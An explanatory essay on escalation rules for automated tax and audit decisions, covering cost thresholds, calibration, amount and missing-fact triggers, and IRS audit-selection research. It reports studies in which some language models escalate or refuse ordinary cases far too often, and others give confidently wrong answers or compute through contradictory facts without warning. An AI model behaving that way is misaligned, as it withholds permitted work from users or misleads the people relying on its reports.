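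These methods also go out of date as the data and the available experts change. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, lists both changes among the unsolved problems and warns that attackers might steer cases to weaker decision-makers or overload the human ones. A money launderer could try to overload reviewers by triggering hundreds of harmless alerts. A small firm probably doesn't need a learned rejector, because it can get much of the benefit by keeping a table of h for each type of case and each kind of reviewer.

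### When there are too few reviewers

A tax office with a fixed staff can't get another review for $90 in the week before a filing deadline, so the effective cost of a review is then higher than r.

Suppose 160 cases in one week pass the $90 test, but the reviewers can handle only 100. The office should rank the cases by (e − h)L and review the top 100. If reviewing the hundredth case prevents an average loss of $250, then $250 replaces $90 in the test that week. The threshold at L = $1,200 rises from 9.5 to about 22.8 percent, while at L = $12,000 it rises only from 2.75 to about 4.1 percent. Small cases are therefore the first to go unreviewed, and more of the missed escalations fall on the people in those cases, even though $1,200 may matter a great deal to them.

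Economists call the extra $160 a shadow price. It is the value of one more review beyond its own cost, so a manager can also use it to judge when hiring would pay. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) derives the general result that, with a limited budget, the best policy treats a case only if the benefit exceeds the cost multiplied by a price that the budget determines. A requirement to treat some minimum number of cases has the opposite effect, making marginal cases easier to accept. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar equivalence for language models that may refuse to answer. Limiting the number of follow-ups after needless refusals has the same effect as charging a fixed price for each one.

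A review delays other cases more when the queue is long, so the threshold should change with the queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social media platforms, where software decides which posts a person should check. Platforms typically use fixed thresholds, which send too many posts to reviewers in busy periods and too few in quiet ones. The paper's algorithm sends a post for review only if the loss this could avoid exceeds the delay it would impose on other posts, which the algorithm estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations it did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. The model assumes that human reviewers always find the truth, which makes any rule that uses them look better than it would in practice. The main point still applies to tax, where a doubtful share sale may deserve a review in February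 but not in the second week of April, when more cases are waiting.

### When the reported error rate is wrong

Suppose an error costs L = $1,200, and the system reports a 5 percent chance of error but is wrong 12 percent of the time. At the reported rate, acting has an expected cost of $60, which is less than the $114 cost of a review, so the system acts. At the true rate, the expected cost of acting is $144, so the firm loses an average of $30 on each case it doesn't send to review.

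Overestimating the error rate also costs money. If the system reports a 12 percent error rate but errs 5 percent of the time, the firm pays $114 for a review when acting would have cost $60. A wrong estimate does no harm if it is on the same side of the threshold as the true error rate. At L = $12,000, a reported 5 percent is above the 2.75 percent threshold, so the system escalates even though it has understated its error rate.

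*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies the same inequality to a small AI model that can hand its work to a larger one. Shaikh proves that calibration error sets an upper bound on how much worse the policy can do than the best possible one, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a more sophisticated rule for routing cases.

Current language models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a stated confidence of about 98 percent but was right about 82 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs. At L = $1,200, the cost of acting calculated from GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence would be $24, but the true figure is $216.

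A legal test produced a worse failure. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to choose the correct holding (the legal rule a court's decision establishes) from a list that sometimes didn't contain it. When the list had no correct holding, the model still picked one 60 percent of the time, and its average stated confidence in those picks was 91 percent. Rejecting answers below 90 percent confidence removed many of the mistakes, but a designer can find such a cutoff only by testing on cases with known answers.

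A buyer also cannot judge a model's calibration from its accuracy or age. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Five scored worse than someone who guesses at random and always states 25 percent. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and the worst calibrated was one of Google's most recent models.

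Poorly calibrated scores can still rank cases. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of resolving open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis. It resolved 9 of 87, though its estimates averaged 62 percent. It resolved 4 of the 17 that it had rated at 75 percent or more, and 5 of the other 70. If an office has a fixed number of reviewers and its cases involve similar amounts, a ranking like this is enough to choose which cases to review. When the amounts differ, the office needs a calibrated estimate of e to compare a small, doubtful case with a larger, less doubtful one.

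A designer can often repair the scores by recalibrating them, which means collecting finished cases with known answers, grouping them by the error rate the system reported, and replacing each reported rate with the observed one. If the system was wrong in 12 percent of the cases where it reported 5 percent, the rule should use 12 percent. This works only if the scores are related to how often the system is wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing an author's age and found that for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong.

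Recalibration can also leave very little to automate. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) set the cost of sending a support ticket to a person at 1 and the cost of routing it wrongly at 5, so software had to be at least 80 percent confident to act. After recalibration, seven of eight language-model setups routed none of the 1,000 test tickets. The eighth routed 19, all correctly, and saved 1.9 percent compared with sending every ticket to a person. A firm with results like these would avoid costly mistakes, but would also find that the software isn't ready for the job.

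If errors in the estimates remain, it may be better to set a separate threshold for each category. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, is not optimal when the probabilities are inaccurate, and that separate thresholds do better. An audit-selection system could use one threshold for returns it would select for audit and another for returns it would leave alone.

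### What language models do when they can escalate

Many designers don't calculate a threshold and just tell a language model to ask a person when it is unsure. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how eight models behave when they can escalate a decision to a person. The main tests used recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments on Wikipedia and film ratings. In each trial, the model predicted what the person had decided, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt also included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example that 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received their loan.

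The researchers compared cases with different accuracy figures to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. The thresholds ran from 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to over 100 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100 percent means that, on the fitted trend, the model would escalate most cases even with perfect accuracy. Model size did not predict the threshold. The smaller of two Qwen3.5 models had a threshold of 56 percent and the larger one 81 percent.

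Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 53 percent is right if an error costs about twice as much as a review, while Llama 4 Maverick's 92 percent is right if an error costs more than twelve times as much. The basic prompt gave no costs, so neither threshold was wrong in itself. But a firm that replaces one model with another could drastically change its escalation rule without noticing. None of the eight models is among the strongest in late 2026, so the spread between their thresholds matters more than the individual figures.

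The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalations. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 percent. This measure is indirect, since a model may escalate for reasons other than a low estimate of its accuracy. Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80 percent against a true accuracy of 78 percent, but it was 38 percentage points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments. A tax firm that checks calibration only across all its returns could miss similar opposite errors on wages and share sales.

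DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct the behaviour of two models. They set the cost of an error at four times that of an escalation, which makes 75 percent the right threshold, and counted how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost.

| Prompt or setting | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
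| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B, because the model predicted better but also escalated less. Lei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a question-answering test. With reasoning turned on, four models were more accurate on questions that had an answer, but they also answered more questions they should have refused. Asking models to assess the risk of each question before answering also had inconsistent results. A likely reason is that those models had to guess the cost of an error, whereas DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju supplied the cost ratio.

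Fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) produced the best results. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy figure from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on film ratings, which the training had left out.

This near-perfect result depended on telling the model how accurate it was likely to be. Without that figure, it made one up, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and calculated correctly from it. Its score fell to about 84 percent overall and to between 48 and 68 percent at a cost ratio of 4, where the decision is most sensitive to the estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same point about training, that penalizing wrong answers encourages the model to abstain but doesn't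 ensure that it can estimate its chance of success.

It is therefore better to measure e on finished cases and apply the formula in ordinary code, which does the arithmetic reliably without fine-tuning. Putting the threshold in a prompt is riskier. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that one Qwen model weighted its own confidence roughly 1.5 times as heavily as the threshold in its instructions. It answered too readily at higher confidence levels.

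### Limits of the formula

The formula requires a monetary value for L, but some losses don't have one. Penalties and interest are already amounts of money, and *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) prices AI systems' errors on household tax cases in this way. The harm from a wrongly frozen bank account or a lost right of appeal is much harder to price.

A designer can get around part of this problem by calculating how large L must be to justify a review. If e is 5 percent, h is 2 percent and a review costs $90, the review is worth doing whenever L exceeds $3,000. The designer then has to judge only whether wrongly freezing the account does more than $3,000 of harm, which is easier than naming an exact sum. Language models are a doubtful source for that judgment. Lei and colleagues compared how language models and 25 people ranked the seriousness of different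 errors, and found a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That may be good enough to sort cases roughly, but not to put a dollar figure on the harm. If a right is too important to trade against staff costs, the designer should make the review compulsory instead of using the formula.

L also depends on the direction of the mistake. If a bank's software proposes freezing an account, L is the harm to an innocent client, but if it proposes releasing a payment, L is the damage from letting a crime go through. Using one average for both would make the bank review too many decisions of one kind and too few of the other.

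Another weakness is that a reviewer may struggle with the same cases as the system. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) sent a human expert the 7.5 percent of hard mathematics questions on which an AI model had reasoned longest. The model's error rate on the remaining questions fell from about 3 percent to less than 1 percent, although the same method did not help OpenAI's o3. Zellinger and Thomson assumed in their calculation that the expert was always right, but they warn of "accuracy drag", in which the reviewer's error rate rises because the escalated questions are hard for people too.

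The value of h should be the reviewers' error rate on escalated cases, which may be much higher than their overall rate. The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose reviewers leave 2 percent of ordinary cases wrong but 10 percent of escalated ones. At L = $1,200, using the higher rate raises the threshold from 9.5 to 17.5 percent. If the system errs 12 percent of the time, a review then costs $210 on average and acting without one costs $144, so the case should no longer go to a reviewer.

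A single error can also affect many cases. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system misreads a new form, and that the mistake would cost $300 on each of 500 returns. The expected loss is $30 per return, so a $90 review costs more than it is expected to save if each return is considered separately. But the expected loss across all 500 returns is $15,000, and reviewing just one of them would probably expose the fault. A designer should treat cases that share a possible cause of error as a single case with a large L, at least until someone has checked the first few.

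Finally, e is meaningful only when there is a correct answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person had decided, so in the loan cases a wise refusal counts as an error if the lender approved the loan. Similarly, a tax office that tests its software against past audits measures agreement with its auditors, including their mistakes. In an appendix, the researchers also tested six models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, which have no objectively correct answer. The models escalated between 68 and 100 percent of these dilemmas, and the accuracy figure made little difference. That caution is sensible, but the formula can't justify it, because nobody can measure an error rate without knowing what counts as an error. For the same reason, a contested-law trigger has to depend on the state of the law instead of the system's error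 rate.

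## Escalate by the amount at stake

Escalating a decision by the amount at stake only requires comparing that amount with a set sum, so it needs no confidence score or legal interpretation. Financial auditors' materiality levels and banks' reporting thresholds work similarly.

A review pays when L exceeds r/(e − h), so a single dollar threshold is right only if reviewers improve on the system by the same margin in every case, and in practice the margin varies. If the system gets 10 percent of share sales wrong and the reviewer 1 percent, a $90 review pays once L passes $1,000. For wages that the system copies from an employer's form, the error rates might be 0.4 and 0.1 percent, and the same review pays only above $30,000. A firm that sets $5,000 for both will miss share sales worth reviewing, those with $1,000 to $5,000 at stake, and spend hours checking wages that are almost always correct.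 It can avoid much of this by setting a separate threshold for each main type of entry.

### Choosing the sum

The amount at stake can mean several figures. Suppose the dentist's draft return shows taxable income of $300,000 and tax of $90,000. This time the system has filled in the missing purchase price by copying the $60,000 sale price, so the draft reports no gain on the shares. If the shares cost nothing, the tax is $18,000 too low. The firm escalates amounts above $5,000 or, if it uses a relative measure, above 10 percent of income.

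| Measure | Figure | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax due on the whole return | $90,000 | Yes |
| Tax due on the share sale in the draft | $0 | No |
| Largest possible adjustment to the tax | $18,000 | Yes |
| Penalty exposure | $3,600 | No |
| Largest possible adjustment relative to income | 6 percent | No |

A review threshold based on the tax due on the whole return would mostly select prosperous clients. It would send a prosperous dentist's return to a reviewer every year, even when nothing in it is doubtful. A threshold based on the tax due on a single entry has a more serious flaw, because it relies on the calculation that may be wrong. If the system leaves out income, it calculates no tax on that income, so the omission can't trigger a review.

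The largest possible adjustment avoids both problems. To find it, the firm recalculates the tax with the highest and lowest values the uncertain figure could take, then compares the results with the draft. This gives an upper limit, which may be far above the real error, which would be only $2,400 if the shares cost $52,000. The firm should therefore narrow the range where it can, for example by looking up the share price in the years when the owner could have bought the shares.

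Under section 6662 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Imposition of accuracy-related penalty on underpayments*, a taxpayer who substantially understates their income tax owes a penalty of 20 percent of the resulting underpayment. An individual's understatement is substantial if it exceeds the greater of $5,000 or 10 percent of the correct tax. The dentist's correct tax would be $108,000, which makes the threshold $10,800. The $18,000 understatement exceeds it, so the penalty is $3,600. For taxpayers who claim the section 199A deduction for business income, the 10 percent becomes 5 percent. Most corporations face a separate test with higher dollar amounts.

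The penalty jumps sharply at the threshold. An understatement of $10,700 on the dentist's return would bring no penalty under this test, while one of $10,900 would cost $2,180. Someone who owes $4,000 and reports nothing has understated their entire tax, but the amount is still below $5,000. That person may still face a penalty, because section 6662 also penalises negligence at 20 percent, with no minimum amount. The IRS's *Accuracy-related penalty*, a guidance page for taxpayers, lists leaving out income shown on a Form 1099 as an example of negligence.

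A trigger based on penalty exposure also misses overpayments, such as the $15,600 that the dentist could lose if the system entered a purchase price of zero. Such a trigger suits a preparer worried about penalties better than it suits the client or the treasury.

An error's size relative to income shows how hard it would hit the person. Suppose the dentist's receptionist earns $30,000 and the system wrongly denies a $3,600 tax credit. The error is under $5,000 but equals 12 percent of the receptionist's income. A percentage threshold alone would be too lenient for high earners, since a client who earns $5 million could have a $500,000 error without exceeding a 10 percent threshold. A firm can cover both cases by escalating when the largest possible adjustment, in either direction, exceeds $5,000 or 10 percent of income, whichever is lower. Both the dentist's share sale and the receptionist's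 credit would then go to a reviewer.

### A limit on the largest unreviewed error

If every entry whose largest possible adjustment reaches $5,000 goes to a reviewer, no unreviewed entry can misstate the tax by more than $5,000, even if the firm doesn't know how often its system is wrong. A confidence threshold can't guarantee this, because a badly calibrated system may assign full confidence to a $120,000 mistake. The limit applies to each entry, so ten errors of $4,000 could still pass unreviewed on one return unless the firm also sets a limit for the whole return. Reviewed entries can also be wrong, at the rate h.

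An inspector doesn't need access to the AI model to check whether a firm escalated every decision over its threshold amount. The firm's log should show the amount, the threshold in force that day, and the reviewer's decision. The inspector recalculates the amounts for a few returns, lists every entry over the threshold, and looks for any without a reviewer's decision. Escalation based on the model's confidence score is harder to check, because the inspector may need the exact version of the model that produced the score.

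The same simplicity makes the trigger easy to avoid for a client who knows the threshold.

### Large routine cases and small repeated errors

Many large entries are routine. Suppose a firm prepares 20,000 returns and 1,000 contain an entry above the threshold. Most of these entries are salaries, mortgage interest and equipment with an invoice. If the system gets 0.5 percent of them wrong, the firm pays $90,000 for 1,000 reviews and finds at most five errors. The reviews save more than they cost only if the errors average more than $18,000. Smaller but more doubtful entries wait in the queue or never reach it. The firm could set a higher threshold for entries that match a record from an employer or bank.

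Small errors that repeat are a more serious weakness. Suppose the system uses last year's figure for a deduction and overcharges each of the 20,000 clients by $150:

20,000 × $150 = $3,000,000

None of the errors comes near $5,000, so none triggers a review. Lowering the threshold below $150 would send every return to a reviewer, at a cost of $1.8 million. Reviewing five returns would cost $450 and very likely reveal the fault. The clients probably won't find it themselves, because paying an accountant to look for a $150 error could cost more than the error. If the error lowered the clients' tax instead, the treasury would lose the $3 million.

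AI systems make small, consistent errors. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave models all the information they needed to calculate personal income tax returns, and the best model got fewer than a third exactly right. When the test allowed a $5 difference in the tax or refund, 15 to 20 percent more returns passed. The models consistently misused the tax tables, which give one figure for each narrow band of income. Calculating from the tax rates instead will often give a result that is a few dollars off.

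Newer models do better, especially when they write software. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested GPT-6 on returns from the same benchmark. Unaided, it got 38 percent exactly right, or 54 percent under more lenient scoring. With web search, it got 66 percent exactly right. The researchers then had GPT-6 turn the tax forms into a program and correct it against a separate set of worked returns. The finished program got all 51 test returns right.

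Software changes the pattern of errors as well as their number. A model that works out each return afresh makes scattered mistakes, but a program with one faulty line repeats the mistake for every client the line applies to. A program that Claude Opus 5.5 produced by the same method filled in 97.6 percent of the boxes correctly but got only 85 percent of whole returns right. Han and colleagues point out that matching a finite set of test returns doesn't prove that a program is right for every taxpayer.

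A firm can catch repeated errors by adding a second trigger, based on the total possible error across returns. In the programs that Han and colleagues describe, each calculated box on a form has its own function, a small block of code. The firm can count the returns that use a function and multiply by the largest error it thinks likely on each. At $150 a return, the total passes a $5,000 trigger on the 34th return. A reviewer then checks the function on a few of those returns, and the result applies to every return that uses it.

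Nobody knows the $150 in advance, but a firm can estimate it by running the old and new versions of the program on last year's returns and comparing the results. If a change in the law doesn't explain the difference, a person should look at the code before the firm files anything.

### The price of errors and refusals in 100 tax cases

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme calculated what an AI tax adviser's mistakes and refusals would cost. They used the 100 test cases in the SARA dataset that require calculating how much tax a person owes. SARA covers nine sections of US federal tax law, which its makers edited to be self-contained and unambiguous. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar.

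The cost formula treats overpayments and underpayments very differently:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| The system overstates the tax | The whole overstatement |
| It understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10 percent of the correct tax, whichever is greater | 20 percent of the understatement |
| It understates the tax by less than that | $0 |
| It abstains | $270 |
| It gives the correct tax | $0 |

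The average over the 100 cases is the system's break-even price, the least a firm could charge per case if it covered its customers' losses. It excludes computing costs, which stayed below $1 a question. The $270 used for r is an IRS figure for what the average American spends on filing taxes. The formula includes no cost for a professional's mistakes, so h is effectively zero.

The cheapest arrangement used statutes that people had already translated into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The model was given five similar cases with their translations, which is called a few-shot method. It then translated the facts of the new case, and Prolog did the calculation. If the program failed to run properly within ten seconds, the system abstained. A double-checked version ran the model twice and abstained unless both answers agreed.

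The last two columns of this table split each cost by applying the $270 charge to the number of abstentions.

| Few-shot system | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per case | From abstentions | From errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single run | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 | $13.50 | $2.28 |
| GPT-5, double-checked | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 | $27.00 | $2.28 |
| GPT-4.1, single run | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 | $13.50 | $234.49 |
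| GPT-4.1, double-checked | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 | $37.80 | $2.28 |

Double-checking GPT-5 removed a third of its errors and nearly doubled its cost. The cost of errors did not change, so the removed errors were almost certainly understatements too small to add to that cost. (The paper's discussion gives $15.78 as the price of the double-checked version, but its results table gives it as the price of the single run.)

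The five extra abstentions cost $1,350 and avoided three errors, or $450 per error. The second run is worthwhile only if such an error costs more than $450 on average. Under the formula, such an error costs nothing. The researchers assume that relying on an AI system isn't negligent in itself, but if the IRS found the taxpayer negligent, a $2,250 understatement would bring a $450 penalty. The treasury loses $450 from an understatement of only $450. A tax authority that used the formula would count a $4,900 shortfall as costing nothing, even if it recurred on thousands of returns.

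For GPT-4.1, double-checking also removed three errors, but this time it saved a lot of money because the errors were large. The cost of errors fell by about $23,200 across the 100 cases, while nine more abstentions added $2,430. The estimates are uncertain, though, because one or two large mistakes can dominate the average. The 90 percent margin of error on GPT-4.1's single run was about $342 either way, which is more than the cost itself.

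Llama 3.3 70B's results show why a limit on large errors is useful. The model made 91 errors and cost about $1,066 a case when it calculated the tax directly. When it instead wrote Prolog programs for the statutes and the facts, it made only 43 errors but cost about $252,000 a case. Most of that must come from huge overstatements of the tax, because answering "zero tax" every time cost only $16,227 a case. A rule that sent any case above a set amount of calculated tax to a person would have caught those overstatements.

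A second run may also repeat the first run's mistake. Three of the four systems in the table have the same error cost of $2.28, which suggests that the same mistake passed both checks. When GPT-5's few-shot answer had to match one from a different method, direct calculation, the error cost fell to $0.18 a case. But the system then abstained on 24 cases, and the total cost rose to $64.98.

A firm could make better use of a second run by checking how far apart the two answers are. If the runs give $12,400 and $12,520 and one of them is right, the error is at most $120, less than the $270 cost of a review. If the second answer is $31,000 instead, a review is worth considering. The study did not test this approach, but it would add an amount trigger to the second run at almost no extra cost.

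These are 2025 models, so their error counts are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models do better on SARA, but also that exposure to the test during training partly inflates models' scores. The cases are also unusual, since the cost of always answering zero implies an average tax of over $80,000, far more than most households owe. The $15.78 is not a realistic price for an ordinary tax service, because the law was unambiguous and people had translated it by hand.

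### Amounts and audit selection

When a tax authority's software picks returns for audit, it is escalating them to a person. It can rank returns by how likely the taxpayer is to have underpaid at all, or by how much the taxpayer has probably underpaid. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compares the two methods using nearly 72,000 random IRS audits from 2010 to 2014. In each simulation, the software chose 0.644 percent of taxpayers, or about 1.1 million a year. The figures below come from random forests, which combine many decision trees.

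| Ranking | Tax found per year | Audits that found no more than $200 | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of underpaying by more than $200 | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Expected underpayment | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

Ranking by amount found more than three times as much tax as ranking by likelihood, and moved audits towards people with high incomes. Ranking by likelihood selected nobody from the top fifth of earners, probably because underpayments are easier to predict at lower incomes. But ranking by amount would also have put about 262,000 people a year through an audit that found little or nothing, compared with 39,000 under the likelihood ranking.

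The advantage disappeared when Black and colleagues fixed the budget at $125 million instead of fixing the number of audits. Selecting audits by expected amount then found $2.2 billion, while selecting them by likelihood found $3.7 billion. Audits of the highest earners could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, so a few large cases used up the budget. Large entries can fill a firm's review queue in the same way.

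An authority can correct for this by ranking returns by expected tax per dollar of audit cost. In the simulation, this raised the amount model's total to $21.1 billion, but nearly all the audits fell on people with low incomes, whom the IRS can audit cheaply by post. Some of that money may not have been owed. The IRS treats a failure to reply as an admission, and Black and colleagues cite a study of postal audits in which up to 75 percent of taxpayers lost because they never received the letter, didn't reply, or sent an insufficient reply.

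*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra $1 spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for the lower half. Black and colleagues, who reached a different conclusion, counted only examiners' time and simulated a new way of choosing which tax returns to audit, whereas this study used the agency's detailed internal accounts. An authority should therefore check what its cost figures include before it ranks audits by return on spending.

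The choice of amount also affects racial disparities. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The study, published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, covers about 148 million returns for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against voter records from North Carolina.

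Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers with low and middle incomes. Software selects most of these returns for audit, and race is not one of its inputs. The researchers simulated other ways of choosing the same number of EITC returns:

| Selection of EITC returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
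| Actual audits for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted underpayment from any source | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Both simulated rankings use dollar amounts, one the overclaimed credit and the other the total underpayment. The IRS's main program for these audits looks for overclaimed credits. These often involve a child whom the taxpayer may not claim, an error that the researchers estimate occurs on 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of other claimants' returns. The largest total underpayments mostly come from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and a disproportionate share of these people are not Black.

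Counting only credits also limits how large an error can appear. The EITC for 2014 could not exceed $6,143, while hidden income has no such limit. A tax preparation firm with a $6,200 escalation threshold would therefore never have sent a wrong EITC figure to a reviewer, although the average credit of $2,122 is a lot of money for a low-paid worker.

Ranking returns by total underpayment would raise the average sum found per audited return from $5,952 to $10,164. It would also need more skilled staff, because the share of audits on EITC returns with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 percent. Each of those audits costs the IRS about $370, against $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might have to do fewer audits until it had enough trained examiners.

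The researchers also tested whether ranking by likelihood instead of dollars explains the racial gap in audits, and found no consistent effect. Ranking by likelihood raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when the target was total underpayment, but lowered it when the target was overclaimed credits. If the authority counts only one kind of error, ranking by amount can therefore move audits towards higher incomes without reducing racial disparities.

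Even if the IRS had ranked claimants perfectly by overclaimed credits, it would have audited 2.31 percent of Black claimants and 1.23 percent of others, a smaller gap than the real one. Poor predictions seem to explain part of the difference. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, but the father's social security number is missing for 54 percent of Black claimants' returns and 37 percent of others'. The IRS would still lack those numbers if it changed the dollar threshold.

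## Escalate when facts are missing or conflict

A facts trigger checks directly for gaps in the evidence, such as a father's missing social security number. Often the right response is to ask the taxpayer, an employer or a broker, who can supply the fact in one reply without involving a reviewer.

A designer needs to separate four situations, here for a client who has sold some shares:

| Situation | Example | First step |
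|---|---|---|
| A required fact is absent | The file has no purchase price | Ask the client or the broker |
| Two facts conflict | The broker's statement gives $9,000 and the client's spreadsheet $2,000 | Show the client both figures and ask for the original record |
| A fact is present but unproven | The client remembers paying $9,000 and has no record of it | Ask for evidence, then have a person judge whether it is enough |
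| A fact is absent but cannot change the result | The client sold the shares inside a retirement account, where the sale isn't taxable | Note the gap and carry on |

The software can test whether a missing fact matters by recalculating the tax across the range of values the fact could take. If the tax stays the same, nobody needs to ask about it. The test should cover later years too, since a figure that doesn't affect this year's tax may change the loss the client carries forward.

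The trigger also depends on the software detecting that a fact is missing. If a system fills a blank purchase price with zero, or copies the sale price into it, the field looks complete and the trigger does not activate. Each figure therefore needs a label showing its source, such as a document, the client's own statement, an estimate or a default value. The trigger can then treat a default value like a blank.

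### What an answer is worth

Suppose a client sells shares for $10,000 and the purchase price is missing. Based on old share prices, the firm thinks there is a 70 percent chance the client paid $9,000 and a 30 percent chance the client paid $2,000. The gain is then either $1,000 or $8,000, and the tax at 15 percent is either $150 or $1,200.

If the firm assumes $150, it has a 30 percent chance of being wrong by $1,050:

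0.3 × $1,050 = $315

Other guesses are worse. Assuming $1,200 gives an expected error of $735. Entering $465, the average of the two possible taxes, gives an expected error of $441 and is certain to be wrong.

The value of information is the amount by which learning a fact reduces the expected loss. Here it is $315, because knowing the price eliminates the error. A $25 enquiry that gets the answer saves $290 on average. A reviewer who costs $100 and doesn't have the price can only make the same guess as the software, so e and h are both 30 percent and the review prevents no loss.

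| Who decides | Expected cost without the price | Expected cost with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $315 | $25 |
| Reviewer | $415 | $125 |

The enquiry is worth its $25 cost even if the firm is fairly confident. With a 97 percent chance that the shares cost $9,000, the expected error is still $31.50. The enquiry is also worthwhile if many clients don't reply. At the original odds, a reply only has to be more than 8 percent likely, since 8 percent of $315 is about $25.

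Sometimes a case needs both the missing fact and a reviewer. Suppose the client bought the shares in several batches, and the software would still pick the wrong figure 30 percent of the time after reading the broker's records. Getting the records and letting the software decide now costs $340, while sending the case to a reviewer without the records costs $415. Both cost more than guessing, which costs $315, so a firm that considered each option alone would reject both. Getting the records and sending them to a reviewer who makes no mistakes costs $125.

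Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditioned Advice* that a system should buy information for a decision-maker only if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee, and that it should compare decision-makers by their cost when each has the information most useful to them. They also show that a system that learns separately who should decide and what information to provide can settle on the wrong combination, even with only two decision-makers and one source of information. A firm should therefore collect the records before the case enters a reviewer's queue, unless only the reviewer can get them.

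### Models that calculate through a contradiction

Ordinary code can find an empty field or compare two numbers. Letters, emails and interview notes are harder to check, so a firm may want a language model to look for gaps and conflicts in them. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested models on this task using 91 cases from SARA, the set of simplified US tax problems. They made 78 versions that lacked a necessary number and 108 that contained a contradiction about marital status, filing status or dependants. Six models received the statute and the facts, and had to return the tax in dollars, or a blank answer if the facts did not determine it.

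In one case, Alice earned $39,212 and filed separately from her spouse, so her tax was $6,621. When the researchers removed her income, GPT-5 mini abstained. When they restored it and added a sentence saying the couple filed jointly, the model returned $6,621 again with no warning.

| Model | Clean cases correct within 10% | Abstained when a number was missing | Abstained on contradictions | Gave the clean-case answer to contradictions |
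|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 76.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 7.4% |

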